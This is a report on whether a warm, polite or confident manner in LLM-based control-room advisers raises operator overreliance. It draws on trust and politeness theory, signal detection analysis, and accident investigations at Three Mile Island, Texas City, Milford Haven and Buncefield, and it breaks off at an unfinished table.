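# Friendly and Confident AI Advisers in Plant Control Rooms: Do They Increase Operator Overreliance?

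## Control rooms, alarms and advisory software

Oil refineries, chemical works and nuclear power stations run day and night, supervised by a few operators in a control room. An advisory system, or adviser, is software that diagnoses faults, predicts alarms or recommends actions, while the operator still makes the decisions and works the controls. Some newer advisers use a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots, so their advice comes in ordinary sentences. Designers can therefore change how friendly or certain a diagnosis sounds without changing the diagnosis itself.

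Operators sometimes accept an adviser's output when it is wrong, which researchers call overreliance. In a plant full of hot, flammable or radioactive material, this can be expensive or deadly. Anyone installing advisory software therefore needs to know whether a warm, polite or confident manner makes overreliance more common. Answering that question requires some knowledge of the operator's job and equipment.

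### The operator's shift

A shift begins with a handover, in which the outgoing operator explains the state of the plant. Cogent's *Control room operations in downstream operations* (2019), a British competence standard for fuel-industry staff, requires the incoming operator to follow the handover procedure before accepting responsibility. After that, the operator checks the process at set intervals, logs and interprets data, corrects any drift and reports any problem he or she cannot solve. A poor handover can leave the next operator unaware of something important. Honeywell's *Effective Shift Handover* lists an informal, unstructured handover among the root causes of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed fifteen people.

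Most of a control room operator's shift is quiet. In *Controlling Complex Technical Systems*, Kluge (2014) describes dim, silent rooms where operators watch pipes, valves and numbers on three or four screens, usually with no direct view of the process. In a refinery, the console operator typically works with a shift leader and two to five field operators, who walk around the units, take samples and check whether the sensors read correctly. A console operator who doubts a reading can therefore phone a field operator and ask them to check it.

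In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) simulated a formaldehyde plant with a fault that only a field operator could repair. A cooling-water system fails, and the console operator has to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, by which time the field operator should have repaired the system.

Slow process responses and conflicting goals make a wrong diagnosis hard to notice and tempting to believe. A control action may produce no visible effect for seconds or minutes, as Kluge points out, so the operator cannot quickly tell whether it was the right one. Taking a unit offline is often the safe choice, but it loses production and leads to a costly restart, so the operator nearly always has a reason to hope that a worrying reading is false. At night, fewer engineers are on site to ask.

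### Controls, alarms and trips

The operator works through a distributed control system (DCS), a network of controllers spread around the plant. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which a supervisory controller sends set points, or target values, to local controllers. Each local controller compares a sensor's measurement with its set point and adjusts a valve, pump or heater to close the gap. The operator watches the results on screen, changes set points and sometimes takes manual control of a valve.

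When something goes out of range, the system raises an alarm. The main alarm standard, ISA-18.2 from the International Society of Automation (ISA), defines an alarm as an audible or visible signal of a malfunction, a process deviation or an abnormal condition "requiring a response", as quoted in Control Engineering's *Implementing Alarm Management per the ANSI/ISA-18.2 Standard*. Siemens (2021), in a white paper on alarm management, concludes that engineers should not configure an alarm if the operator has no need to respond to it. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), adds that every alarm should have a defined response, and that operators should have time to carry it out before the condition gets worse.

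Many plants fall short of this. By the limits suggested on ISA's blog, fewer than six alarms an hour is very likely acceptable for one operator, about twelve is the most a person can manage, and more than thirty is very likely too demanding. Not everyone agrees with these numbers, according to the blog.

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. ISA-18.2 and the safety consultancy exida both give a threshold of about ten alarms in ten minutes. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* defines a flood as starting with a ten-minute period containing more than ten new alarms and lasting until a ten-minute period has fewer than five. In badly performing systems, the peak often exceeds 250 alarms in ten minutes. Floods build up because one fault sets off many alarms. A pump that stops unexpectedly can trigger separate alarms for the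 pump, low flow and low pressure, and each of those conditions may upset equipment further along. Kluge cites an estimate that a severe failure in a nuclear plant could change the status of 500 alarm indicators in the first minute. Emerson, which makes control systems, lists a target of less than 1% of operating time in flood and treats more than 5% as a reason to act.

During an alarm flood, operators miss alarms and lose situation awareness, their grasp of the plant's present state and where it is heading. An adviser that could pick the original fault out of two hundred alarms would be most useful then, but its mistakes would also be hardest to catch because the operator has no time to check them.

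A safety instrumented system provides another layer of protection behind the operator. It consists of sensors, a logic unit and equipment such as shut-off valves, and it automatically brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. This action is called a safety trip. According to NIST, the safety system is often independent of the ordinary control system, so that a failure in the control system does not disable it. Older designs did not connect the two systems. Some modern designs let them communicate, but the safety system must still meet its own international standard, IEC 61511.

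### Where the adviser sits

*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a paper from the Halden research project in Norway, defines the control loop of a nuclear plant as the functions that directly influence the plant's state in real time. Human operators are part of this loop. The type of adviser considered here reads alarms and measurements from the distributed control system and displays a message on a screen. The operator reads the message and decides whether to act, for example by moving a valve. The safety trips take no input from the adviser.

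This independence limits the harm bad advice can do but does not eliminate it. A plant may have no trip for the hazard, or staff may have bypassed the trip for maintenance or a start-up. Even a trip that works as intended causes an unplanned shutdown.

The more often an adviser is wrong, the more the plant depends on the operator to catch its errors. Bye observes that AI engineers may be content with correct answers 94% of the time, whereas nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million. No language model comes with an assurance like that. Bye suggests basing the safety case on the conventional systems around the AI. For an adviser, the safeguards also include the operator, and they are weaker if something about the adviser makes the operator less likely to notice its errors.

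Engineers already use language models offline to search old incident reports, with time to check the results. Bye points out that connecting the same tool to a control-room screen puts it inside the control loop, with the regulatory concerns that apply there.

### A tower that is filling

Suppose a refinery is restarting a distillation tower, a tall column that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Liquid feed flows in at 60 cubic metres an hour, but someone has left the outlet valve at the bottom closed, so the tower is filling up. The level reading climbs and the high-level alarm sounds. The adviser displays a message that the level transmitter (the sensor that reports the level) is probably faulty and that the operator should continue the feed.

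The advice is wrong, and the operator can find that out. The feed meter shows 60 cubic metres an hour and the outlet meter shows zero, so liquid must be collecting somewhere. Pressure at the base of the tower is rising under the extra weight. A field operator could check the gauge on the tower's side. If nobody stops the feed, liquid will eventually reach the top and leave through pipes meant for vapour. The case is invented, though an overfilled tower also played a part at Texas City.

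A diagnosis of sensor failure is plausible, which is part of the trouble, because sensors do fail. The Halden project was already working on software to validate sensor signals in the 1990s.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided what automation can do into four stages. In plain words, it can filter information, integrate it, recommend an action, or act. The filling tower gives an example of each:

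| Stage | What the software would do |
|---|---|
| Filter | Bring the level, feed and outlet readings to the front and hide the rest |
| Integrate | Combine the readings into a diagnosis: faulty transmitter |
| Recommend | Propose an action: continue the feed |
| Act | Hold the feed valve open without waiting for the operator |

Engineers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a plant can pair an automatic diagnosis with a human choice of action. A chat-based adviser mainly integrates information and recommends actions, though it also filters when it summarises a long list of alarms. It does not act as long as the operator keeps the controls. The message about the tower therefore contains a diagnosis and a recommendation, and the operator can accept or reject each separately. A careful operator might find a faulty transmitter quite plausible and still stop the feed until someone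 has looked at the gauge.

### Ways of relying on advice badly

Automation bias means using an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. For example, an operator reads "faulty transmitter" and never opens the flow display. This bias can lead to errors of omission and commission. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. For instance, no message appears while the tower fills, and the operator, used to waiting for messages, does not check the level. In a commission error, the operator acts on wrong automated advice despite contradictory information, such as by continuing the feed when 60 cubic metres an hour are going in and nothing is coming out.

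Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its real error rate warrants. If one in ten of the adviser's sensor-fault diagnoses is wrong, an operator who stops phoning the field operator to check after a dozen correct ones in a row is complacent, even if the thirteenth is also correct. A single accepted mistake does not prove complacency, because someone who checks at a sensible rate will still miss a few errors.

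Overreliance means accepting the adviser's output when it is wrong, which covers more cases than commission error does. If both flow meters had failed and the gauge had been unreadable, an operator who continued the feed would have relied on wrong advice with nothing to contradict it, and a better operator might have made the same mistake.

The opposite failure is underreliance, in which the operator rejects the adviser's output when it is right. On another night the transmitter really has failed and the adviser identifies the fault correctly, but the operator shuts off the feed anyway, which delays the start-up by hours and loses production. Rejecting correct advice to stop the feed would have much worse consequences. Bye uses the term "miscalibrated trust" for both failures, since a user can trust a system that gives wrong answers or distrust one that is always right.

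Operators should practice calibrated deference, following advice more often where it is more likely to be right and checking or overruling it elsewhere. For the tower, they might accept a sensor-fault diagnosis when the flows in and out balance, and send someone to look when they do not. If an adviser's manner made operators more willing to accept all advice, it would reduce underreliance but increase overreliance. Experiments on whether friendliness does harm therefore have to measure acceptance of right advice and wrong advice separately.

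### The parts of a friendly manner

Presentation style is how an adviser delivers its advice, not the content of that advice. "Friendly" is too vague a term for it, because a designer can change at least six aspects of presentation style independently.

Courtesy is the use of polite forms such as "please" and "excuse me". Warmth is friendly, caring or enthusiastic expression that carries no information about the plant. Human likeness covers a name, a face, a voice, or the word "I". Timing is when a message interrupts the operator, such as during a phone call to the field or after the call ends. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, often group courtesy and timing as etiquette, meaning whether an automated aid follows social conventions.

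Stated confidence is the certainty an adviser expresses, either in words such as "certainly" or as a number. Claimed expertise is a statement about the adviser's qualifications, for example that its developers trained it on thirty years of start-up records.

Operators have reason to respond differently to these features. A "please" has no bearing on whether the transmitter is faulty, but a stated confidence of 98% is informative if the adviser is right in about 98 of every 100 cases in which it shows that number. If it is right in only 70 of them, the number is misleading. Similarly, a claim of expertise is useful only to the extent that it is true and relevant to the fault. Timing also matters, because a badly timed interruption can make an operator lose track of another task.

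Here is the wrong advice about the tower in four styles:

| Style | Message on the operator's screen |
|---|---|
| Plain | The high level reading probably comes from a faulty transmitter. Continue the feed at its present rate. |
| Polite | Excuse me. The high level reading probably comes from a faulty transmitter. Please continue the feed at its present rate. Thank you. |
| Warm | Start-ups make for a long night, and I'm so glad to be working through this one with you! The high level reading probably comes from a faulty transmitter. Continue the feed at its present rate. |
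| Confident | The high level reading certainly comes from a faulty transmitter (confidence: 98%). Continue the feed at its present rate. |

All four messages give the same diagnosis and recommend the same action, and an operator who compares the two flow meters has the same grounds for rejecting each of them. To keep the content fixed, the warm message leaves out praise, because "you're doing a great job" would hint that the start-up is on course, which is a claim about the plant. It does use the word "I", which makes it slightly humanlike. The polite and warm messages are also longer than the plain one, so they take more time to read during an alarm flood. A commercial assistant might well combine first-person chat, thanks, reassurance and a flat assertion in one reply. An experiment that compared such a reply with the plain message could show a difference in what operators did, but not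 which feature caused it.

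## Theories of how an adviser's manner changes reliance

The four messages about the filling tower give an operator the same reasons for doubt. If operators still accept one message more often than the others, the cause must be how they respond to the adviser's manner. Psychologists and human factors researchers have several relevant theories of trust, first impressions and politeness. These theories differ on how a friendly adviser would affect operators, and some predict that certain kinds of friendliness would help.

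### How trust forms

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is behaviour, and it does not always match trust. An operator may trust an adviser and still phone the field to check its advice because the procedure requires it, or distrust the adviser and follow it because there is no time to do anything else. So a questionnaire showing that operators trust a friendly adviser more does not establish that they accept more of its mistakes.

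Trust can rest on information about the automation's performance, process or purpose. Performance is what the automation does and how well it has done it so far. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it. An operator running the tower might ask how many of the adviser's last fifty sensor-fault diagnoses were right, whether it compares the feed and outlet flows, and whether the vendor meant it for start-ups or only for steady running. A sentence such as "I'm so glad to be working through this one with you" gives the operator none of this information. It could still affect trust based on purpose, which between people corresponds to a belief in the other's goodwill. Software has no goodwill, but Lee and See note that people may attribute motives to automation as it takes on human characteristics such as speech.

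Lee and See also describe three routes by which such information turns into trust. On the analytic route, a person weighs the evidence, as an operator does when counting past errors. On the analogical route, the person puts the automation in a category and expects it to behave like other members. An adviser that writes like a seasoned shift leader may therefore be trusted like one. Lee and See apply this to etiquette, arguing that good manners help people infer how automation will perform but mislead them if they infer the wrong category. On the affective route, trust comes from feeling, which Lee and See argue influences analysis more than analysis influences feeling. They expect emotion to guide behaviour when rules do not fit and when people lack the attention for a calculated choice, conditions typical of an alarm flood.

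On this account, operators probably trust a warm adviser more than its record justifies, especially when they are busiest. That trust may keep growing, because operators monitor highly trusted automation less and so see fewer of its faults. However, the faults they do notice reduce trust, and a system's worst behaviour affects trust more than its average behaviour does. A friendly manner might therefore matter a good deal in the first month but have very little effect after the first bad diagnosis. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust", and to evaluate any synthetic conversational partner carefully before giving it to operators.

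### Does manner matter once operators know the record?

Hoff and Bashir's *Trust in automation* (2015) reviewed 127 studies and sorted the sources of trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust varies with circumstances such as workload, risk, mood and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from what the person has heard about a system and then from using it.

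In the model, an adviser's manner would mainly affect learned trust. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) interprets the model to mean that a system's appearance and communication style affect trust only as far as people think they affect its performance. If this is right, friendliness works by making the adviser seem more accurate, and it should have little effect on operators who know the adviser's true error rate.

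Other evidence suggests a more direct influence. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a review written for Idaho National Laboratory with language models in nuclear plants in mind, cites a meta-analysis in which an AI system's perceived personality and human likeness predicted trust, as did its performance. The research summary in *Trusting autonomous vehicles as moral agents improves related policy support* likewise lists polite communication among the features that make people more likely to trust automation. However, a system that seems personable may also seem more accurate, so these findings do not establish that the influence is direct. A better test would show operators the adviser's actual record and then vary its manner. Yamani and colleagues also point out that researchers have yet to study trust in language models under the particular risks of nuclear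 operations.

### Warm but less capable?

Research on first impressions gives a reason to expect the opposite effect. According to Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, in *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (2007), people judge one another on two dimensions, warmth (whether others mean well) and competence (whether they can act on those intentions). People who seem both warm and competent get uniformly positive reactions.

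However, *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (2002), by Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, proposed that people often see a social group as warm but not very competent, or as competent but cold. If operators judge software in the same way, a chatty adviser might seem pleasant but not very competent. They would then check it more often, which would reduce overreliance and increase underreliance.

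The theory concerns groups of people, and it does not establish that the same pattern holds for programs. Nor does the common pairing of high warmth with low competence mean that adding warmth to a message makes it seem less competent to readers. Still, Lee and See report a suggestive result from research on websites, where a formal photograph of the author made readers trust an article more and an informal one made them trust it less. Chattiness may look just as out of place in a control room, where colleagues speak in short, standard phrases.

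Most operators probably question the adviser's competence, since they don't suspect it of trying to cause harm. But they may well wonder whether management bought it to cut staff, and Yamani and colleagues mention fear for one's job as a reason to avoid such a system. A caring tone might ease that worry, or it might sound like a sales pitch.

### Politeness and the cost of an interruption

The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson based politeness theory on the idea of face, a person's public self-image. As Coelho et al. (2026) summarise it, negative face is the desire to act freely and without imposition, and positive face is the need for others' liking and approval. Miller and Ott, in *Politeness and Etiquette Modeling*, observe that virtually every interaction carries some threat to face, since the hearer must at least shift attention to the speaker. The tower message threatens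 negative face by interrupting the operator and giving an instruction, and positive face by implying that the operator was wrong to worry about the level.

Brown and Levinson expressed the size of the threat as a sum, which Lumer and Buschmeier (2022) give in this form:

W = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R

The weight of an act (W) is the sum of the social distance between speaker S and hearer H (D), the power the hearer has over the speaker (P), and how great an imposition the act is in itself (R). The greater the weight, the more polite the speaker should be. Suppose D, P and R each run from 1 to 5. If a newly installed adviser (D = 4) with less authority than the operator (P = 4) sends a message in a quiet hour (R = 1), the weight is 9. During an alarm flood (R = 5), the same message has a weight of 13 and should be more polite, even though the operator has the least time to read it then.

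Lumer and Buschmeier note that other researchers dispute both the concept of face and the influence of the three terms. They also report that in several studies politeness made robots and software agents more likeable, more persuasive or more effective at getting people to comply, while in others people found it inappropriate.

The formula also suggests that politeness could put an operator on guard. If people are more polite when making bigger requests, unusual politeness signals a bigger request. An operator used to terse messages who suddenly reads "I'm terribly sorry to trouble you, but would you mind continuing the feed?" has some reason to check the message more carefully. This would work only while the politeness stayed unusual, because operators would soon learn to skip an apology that appeared in every message.

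Politeness can also obscure the meaning of a message. *The Risk of Polite Misunderstandings* (Bonnefon, Feeney and De Neys, 2011) reviews evidence that politeness uses up mental resources and leaves people unsure what a speaker really means. The paper describes this as dangerous in situations such as an in-flight emergency, and adds that high-stakes situations are especially likely to produce such misunderstandings. If an adviser says "It might be worth considering whether the transmitter is at fault," it may have found weak evidence of a fault, or it may have found strong evidence and been designed to put it tactfully. The operator cannot tell which, so the polite wording here has also changed the stated confidence.

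Courteous timing is more likely to be useful. In *User Acceptance and Plan Recognition*, Funk and Miller drew up etiquette rules for cockpit software. Under such rules, it is rude to interrupt a meeting with a customer unless the building is on fire. They argue that software that adapts to the user saves work but becomes less predictable, and they doubt that a fighter pilot would trust a partner that always acted silently, even one with a perfect record. For a later helicopter system, they added a display that showed what the software thought the crew was currently doing and let the pilots correct it. The pilots rated the display 4.25 out of 5 for usefulness. An adviser that behaves predictably and waits for the operator to finish a phone call leaves the operator more attention for other things, including checking the adviser.

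### Sensitivity and response bias

An operator who accepts more wrong advice may have become readier to accept advice of any kind, or worse at telling right advice from wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two. Let H be the share of right advice that an operator accepts and F the share of wrong advice that he or she accepts. The formulas, as Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give them, are:

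d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Z(50%) is 0 and Z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is zero for an operator who accepts right and wrong advice equally often, and grows as the two rates move apart. Response bias, c, is negative for an operator who leans towards accepting advice and positive for one who leans towards rejecting it.

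Here are invented figures for a plain adviser and two friendlier versions of it:

| Adviser | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 30% | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| Style that raises all acceptance | 89% | 45% | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Style that hides errors | 67% | 45% | 0.6 | −0.2 |

An experiment that counted only accepted errors would make the two friendlier versions look equally harmful. Suppose the adviser gives 2,000 pieces of advice, of which 1,900 are right. With the plain version, operators reject 380 pieces of good advice and accept 30 errors. With the style that raises all acceptance, they reject only 209 pieces of good advice but accept 45 errors. This trade is worthwhile if accepting an error does less than about eleven times as much harm as rejecting good advice. That might be true of small adjustments to save energy, but it is almost certainly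 not true of a tower that could overflow. With the style that makes errors harder to spot, operators also accept 45 errors, but they reject 627 pieces of good advice. The plant is worse off on both counts, and no weighing of harms and benefits can justify this lower sensitivity. As *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains, the best response bias depends on how often each state of affairs occurs and on the harms and benefits of each outcome.

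People sometimes do better when they accept advice more readily. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people's own view and was right, they adopted its answer in only 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer in 80%. These rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which means that people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and leaned strongly towards rejecting it. The same figures imply that people were right in about 52% of the disagreements, and would have been right in about 62% if they had always adopted the AI's answer. A more persuasive adviser would therefore have helped them if both kinds of error were equally serious, which is seldom true in a plant.

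Benk and Miller showed that an adviser can shift bias without changing sensitivity. They gave 290 people word puzzles that required judging whether a theme was present, some with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who received recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present than people working without AI, but neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their threshold did not differ. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but a study of members of the public solving puzzles is weak evidence for that claim. The study compared kinds of assistance and did not vary tone, so it shows only that researchers can miss a shift in bias if they look at accuracy alone.

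If an adviser's manner never changes, it can't help an operator tell right messages from wrong ones. It can indirectly make them harder to tell apart, though, by taking up reading time, making the diagnosis less clear or making the operator less inclined to open the flow display. Stated confidence can help because it can vary from message to message. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate adviser can lead to better decisions than a more accurate one if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

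### When it pays to check

An operator's decision to open the flow display or phone the field can also be put in numbers. Before looking closely, the operator at the tower thinks overfilling and a faulty transmitter are equally likely, which gives odds of 1 to 1. The level reading has climbed steadily rather than jumping about, and the operator judges this pattern to be four times as likely if the tower is overfilling as if the transmitter is faulty. The odds of overfilling are now 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

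Then the adviser reports no problem with the tower, only a bad transmitter. How far that should reassure the operator depends on how reliable he or she believes the adviser to be. An operator who believes it is right 80% of the time expects this message in 80% of the cases where the transmitter has failed and in 20% of those where the tower is filling. Multiplying the odds gives:

4 × (0.20 ÷ 0.80) = 1, or a 50% chance of overfilling

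An operator who believes the adviser is right 95% of the time gets:

4 × (0.05 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 0.21, or a 17% chance of overfilling

Checking is worthwhile if the chance of overfilling, multiplied by the loss that a check would prevent, exceeds the burden of checking. If the loss is 100 units and the burden is 5, checking is worthwhile when the chance of overfilling is above 5%. During an alarm flood, the burden is greater because a minute on the phone takes the operator away from other alarms. If the burden rises to 30 units, the threshold rises to 30%.

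| Believed reliability | Chance of overfilling | Quiet shift (threshold 5%) | Alarm flood (threshold 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | Check | Check |
| 95% | 17% | Check | Do not check |

On a quiet shift, skipping the check makes sense only if the operator believes the adviser is at least about 98.7% reliable. An operator who accepted the confident message's "98%" would still estimate a 7.5% chance of overfilling and phone to check. In the flood, an operator who believes the adviser is just over 90% reliable would stop checking.

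Both operators act sensibly given what they believe. Lee and See raise the possibility that real operators do the same, and may monitor imperfectly because they are weighing the effort of monitoring against the chance of a failure. The harm comes from overestimating how often the adviser is right. If the adviser is right 80% of the time but its confident or caring tone has persuaded the second operator that it is right 95% of the time, then half the situations that this operator leaves unchecked in the flood are overfilling towers.

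The model may overstate the adviser's usefulness because it treats the message as new evidence. If the adviser bases its diagnosis on the same level trend the operator has already seen, the message adds less information than the multiplication implies, and the true chance of overfilling is higher than the table shows.

The theories of trust only hint at the role of workload. A warm or confident manner can raise the operator's belief in the adviser, while considerate timing can make checking easier. Suppose the adviser holds back minor messages during the flood, which lowers the threshold for checking from 30% to 15%. The second operator, at 17%, now checks, so the considerate timing has undone the harm caused by the adviser's warm manner.

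Experimenters who study an adviser's manner also need to vary the workload. In a quiet simulator, operators might check a warm adviser as often as a plain one, even if warmth had raised their belief in it from 80% to 95%. The difference might appear only when they had many alarms to handle.

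## What accident investigations show about trusted readings and alarms

In the worked example, an operator who overestimated the adviser's reliability stopped checking it. Operators have made similar mistakes with much simpler devices, and official bodies have investigated at length four accidents that involved such mistakes. They happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, and at BP's Texas City refinery and the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005.

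The four accidents show how an experienced crew can fail to notice that an output is wrong, and what the crew would have needed to catch the error. They provide no direct evidence about warmth or confidence, because they happened long before plants had chat-based advisers and the devices involved were lights, gauges and alarms, with no persona or tone of voice.

### A light that showed the command

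On 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island lost its normal supply of feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as designed. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell again, but it stuck open and coolant escaped through it. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the control room's light for this valve showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close it. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed.

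The same valve had stuck open a year earlier, when operators had no indication of its position. The plant installed the light in response, but the light could show the wrong position.

Several other signs contradicted the light. The news site BTW Media lists an unusually hot drain pipe, falling coolant pressure, a filling sump and rising radiation in the containment building. Some of these had an innocent explanation. For example, the relief valve had been leaking slightly for weeks, so a warm drain pipe was nothing new. The operators took about two hours and twenty-two minutes to stop the leak, which they did by closing a second valve on the same line.

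The water level reading in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates pressure in the circuit, also misled the operators. Steam forming in the reactor pushed water up into the tank, which looked full while the reactor was losing coolant, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The President's Commission found that they had had no specific training in the dangers of saturation, when the coolant is at its boiling point and steam can form around the fuel.

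The operators also misread the emergency feedwater supply. Fourteen seconds into the accident, one of them saw that the emergency pumps were running, but a closed valve on each line kept the water from reaching the steam generators. Two lights correctly showed that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The crew took eight minutes to find the problem. A running pump does not show that water is reaching the steam generators, just as a "close" signal does not show that a valve has closed.

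### A level that fell while the tower filled

CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) on Texas City, contains an unusually detailed record of a wrong reading. On 23 March 2005, operators restarted a 52-metre distillation tower after maintenance and pumped liquid into it for more than three hours while almost nothing came out. The level transmitter covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom of the tower, and technicians had not calibrated it for the liquid inside. As the tower filled, the reading fell:

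| Time | Level on the operator's screen | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% (2.6 m) | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% (2.6 m) | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% (2.4 m) | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% (2.4 m) | 48 m |

Ten minutes after the last of these readings, liquid ran over the top of the tower. It passed through the relief valves to a stack open to the air and formed a vapour cloud, which ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

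The board operator, who ran the unit from the central control room, believed the reading. He expected the level to drop as the tower heated up. He had some reason to expect this, because the level had swung widely in most of the 19 start-ups since April 2000.

The flow meters could have shown the board operator that something was wrong. At 10:10 the feed meter read 20,000 barrels a day. The outlet meter was faulty and read 4,100, when probably nothing was leaving. Even with that error, the two readings implied that about 105 cubic metres of liquid an hour were collecting somewhere in the unit. But the readings were on different screens, and the system did not calculate a material balance, which compares what goes in with what comes out. BP had not trained its operators to calculate one either. The night shift had filled the heat exchangers and pipes as well as the tower, but the board operator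 thought it had filled only the tower, so the exchangers and pipes seemed a plausible place for the missing liquid to have gone.

Another clue was the sharp rise in pressure at 12:41, which occurred because the liquid was compressing the gas above it. The crew attributed the rise to overheating, which was not unusual during a start-up, and opened a vent. A field operator could not have checked the level through the sight glass, a window for viewing the liquid, because residue had made it unreadable for several years. The board operator knew this and did not ask for a check.

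In the invented case of the filling tower, the level reading is right and the adviser dismisses it. At Texas City the reading itself was wrong, and an adviser that relied on the same transmitter would probably have described a normal start-up, unless its designers had made it compare the flows. The operator might then have taken its message as a second opinion, although it contained no new information.

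### When no alarm sounds

The Texas City tower had a second high-level alarm that did not depend on the transmitter. It should have sounded during the night shift, when the liquid passed about 2.4 metres, but worn parts had jammed it. CSB found that the board operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had dropped. Neither the procedure nor the training materials gave the level at which this alarm should sound. The transmitter read 97% when he restarted the flow, and the alarm's set point was equivalent to 78%, so an operator who knew the set point could have worked out that the alarm was broken.

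The tower's other high-level alarm did work. It went off at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the explosion, but nobody saw it as a warning because operators routinely filled the tower past that point. During the 19 start-ups, the level rose above the alarm's set point 65 times, and the alarm was on for more than 50 hours. Experimenters have since used simulated plants to study how false and missed alarms change people's responses.

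Something similar happened in the last few minutes. The high-level alarm on the blowdown drum, the vessel receiving the escaping liquid, was also broken. When the pressure spiked at about 1:14 p.m., the board operator announced over the radio that this alarm had not sounded.

At Buncefield, the control room staff relied on alarms even more. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a report by the British regulators responsible for major hazards, describes how petrol began to flow into Tank 912 at 18:50 on 10 December 2005. At 03:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, so the level on the screen stopped rising although the tank was still filling. The three alarms that depended on that gauge could not sound. The staff were in the habit of "working to alarms", waiting for an alarm before they acted. At 05:37 petrol began to spill from the vents in the tank roof.

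A separate switch should have sounded a final alarm and closed the inlet valves automatically, but it worked only if a padlock held its test lever in position. The contractor's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and they left it off. Two faults therefore disabled the tank's gauge, all three alarms and the automatic shutdown.

The flat reading was the main evidence that the gauge was wrong. *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006), an article in the trade magazine *Process Engineering*, reported that petrol was being pumped in at 550 cubic metres an hour and that the tank should have been full by 5:20. The level couldn't have stayed still for two hours at that rate, and anyone who compared the reading with the clock could have seen that.

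But this comparison was difficult to make in the control room. A single screen served more than twenty tanks, and the staff had no direct measurement of the flow from that pipeline. The site was also handling more fuel than before, which left them less time to watch each tank. Some operators set an alarm clock to remind themselves to switch tanks.

Tanker drivers and members of the public noticed the vapour cloud and alerted the staff. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 06:01, and the cloud exploded almost immediately, probably because the firewater pump sparked as it started. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed no one. The industrial estate next door was fairly quiet because it was early on a Sunday.

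An operator who waits for an adviser's messages is in much the same position as the staff who relied on alarms. A talkative adviser might make the problem worse, because an operator who gets a comment on every small change may assume that the adviser would also report a large one. This is conjecture, since the systems at Buncefield and Texas City were not conversational.

### Too many alarms to sort

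At Milford Haven, the operators had more alarms than they could use, and some of their readings were wrong. On 24 July 1994, a distillation tower filled with liquid for several hours because its outlet valve was shut. The control system showed the valve as open, according to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. CSB, which discusses the accident as a forerunner of Texas City, adds that the tower's level and outflow readings were also inaccurate. An operator who checked the valve indication against the outflow reading could therefore have found false support for it.

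A material balance for the whole unit might have revealed the problem but, as at Texas City, the control system did not calculate one and the operators did not know how to. The screens showed the unit in separate, detailed sections, with no overview. Eventually the pressure in the tower rose too high, and a pipe failed at the drum that collects liquid on its way to the flare. The escaping hydrocarbons caught fire and exploded.

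In the last eleven minutes before the explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, according to the figure usually quoted from HSE's investigation. That is one alarm every 2.4 seconds, about twenty-five times the rate that defines an alarm flood. HSE concluded that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also criticised attempts to keep the unit running instead of shutting it down.

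An operator who is sceptical of every instrument can still miss the alarm that matters in a flood like this. Three Mile Island had the same problem on a smaller scale, with more than a hundred alarms in the first few minutes and no way to suppress the unimportant ones. At Texas City, hundreds of alarms registered at 1:20:04 p.m., but the explosion caused them, so they cannot explain why nobody noticed the overfilling during the three hours before it.

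### How much of this was automation bias?

All four crews overrelied on a device, but whether automation bias was the reason depends on what other information was within their reach. A reasonable classification would be:

| Episode | Automation bias? | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
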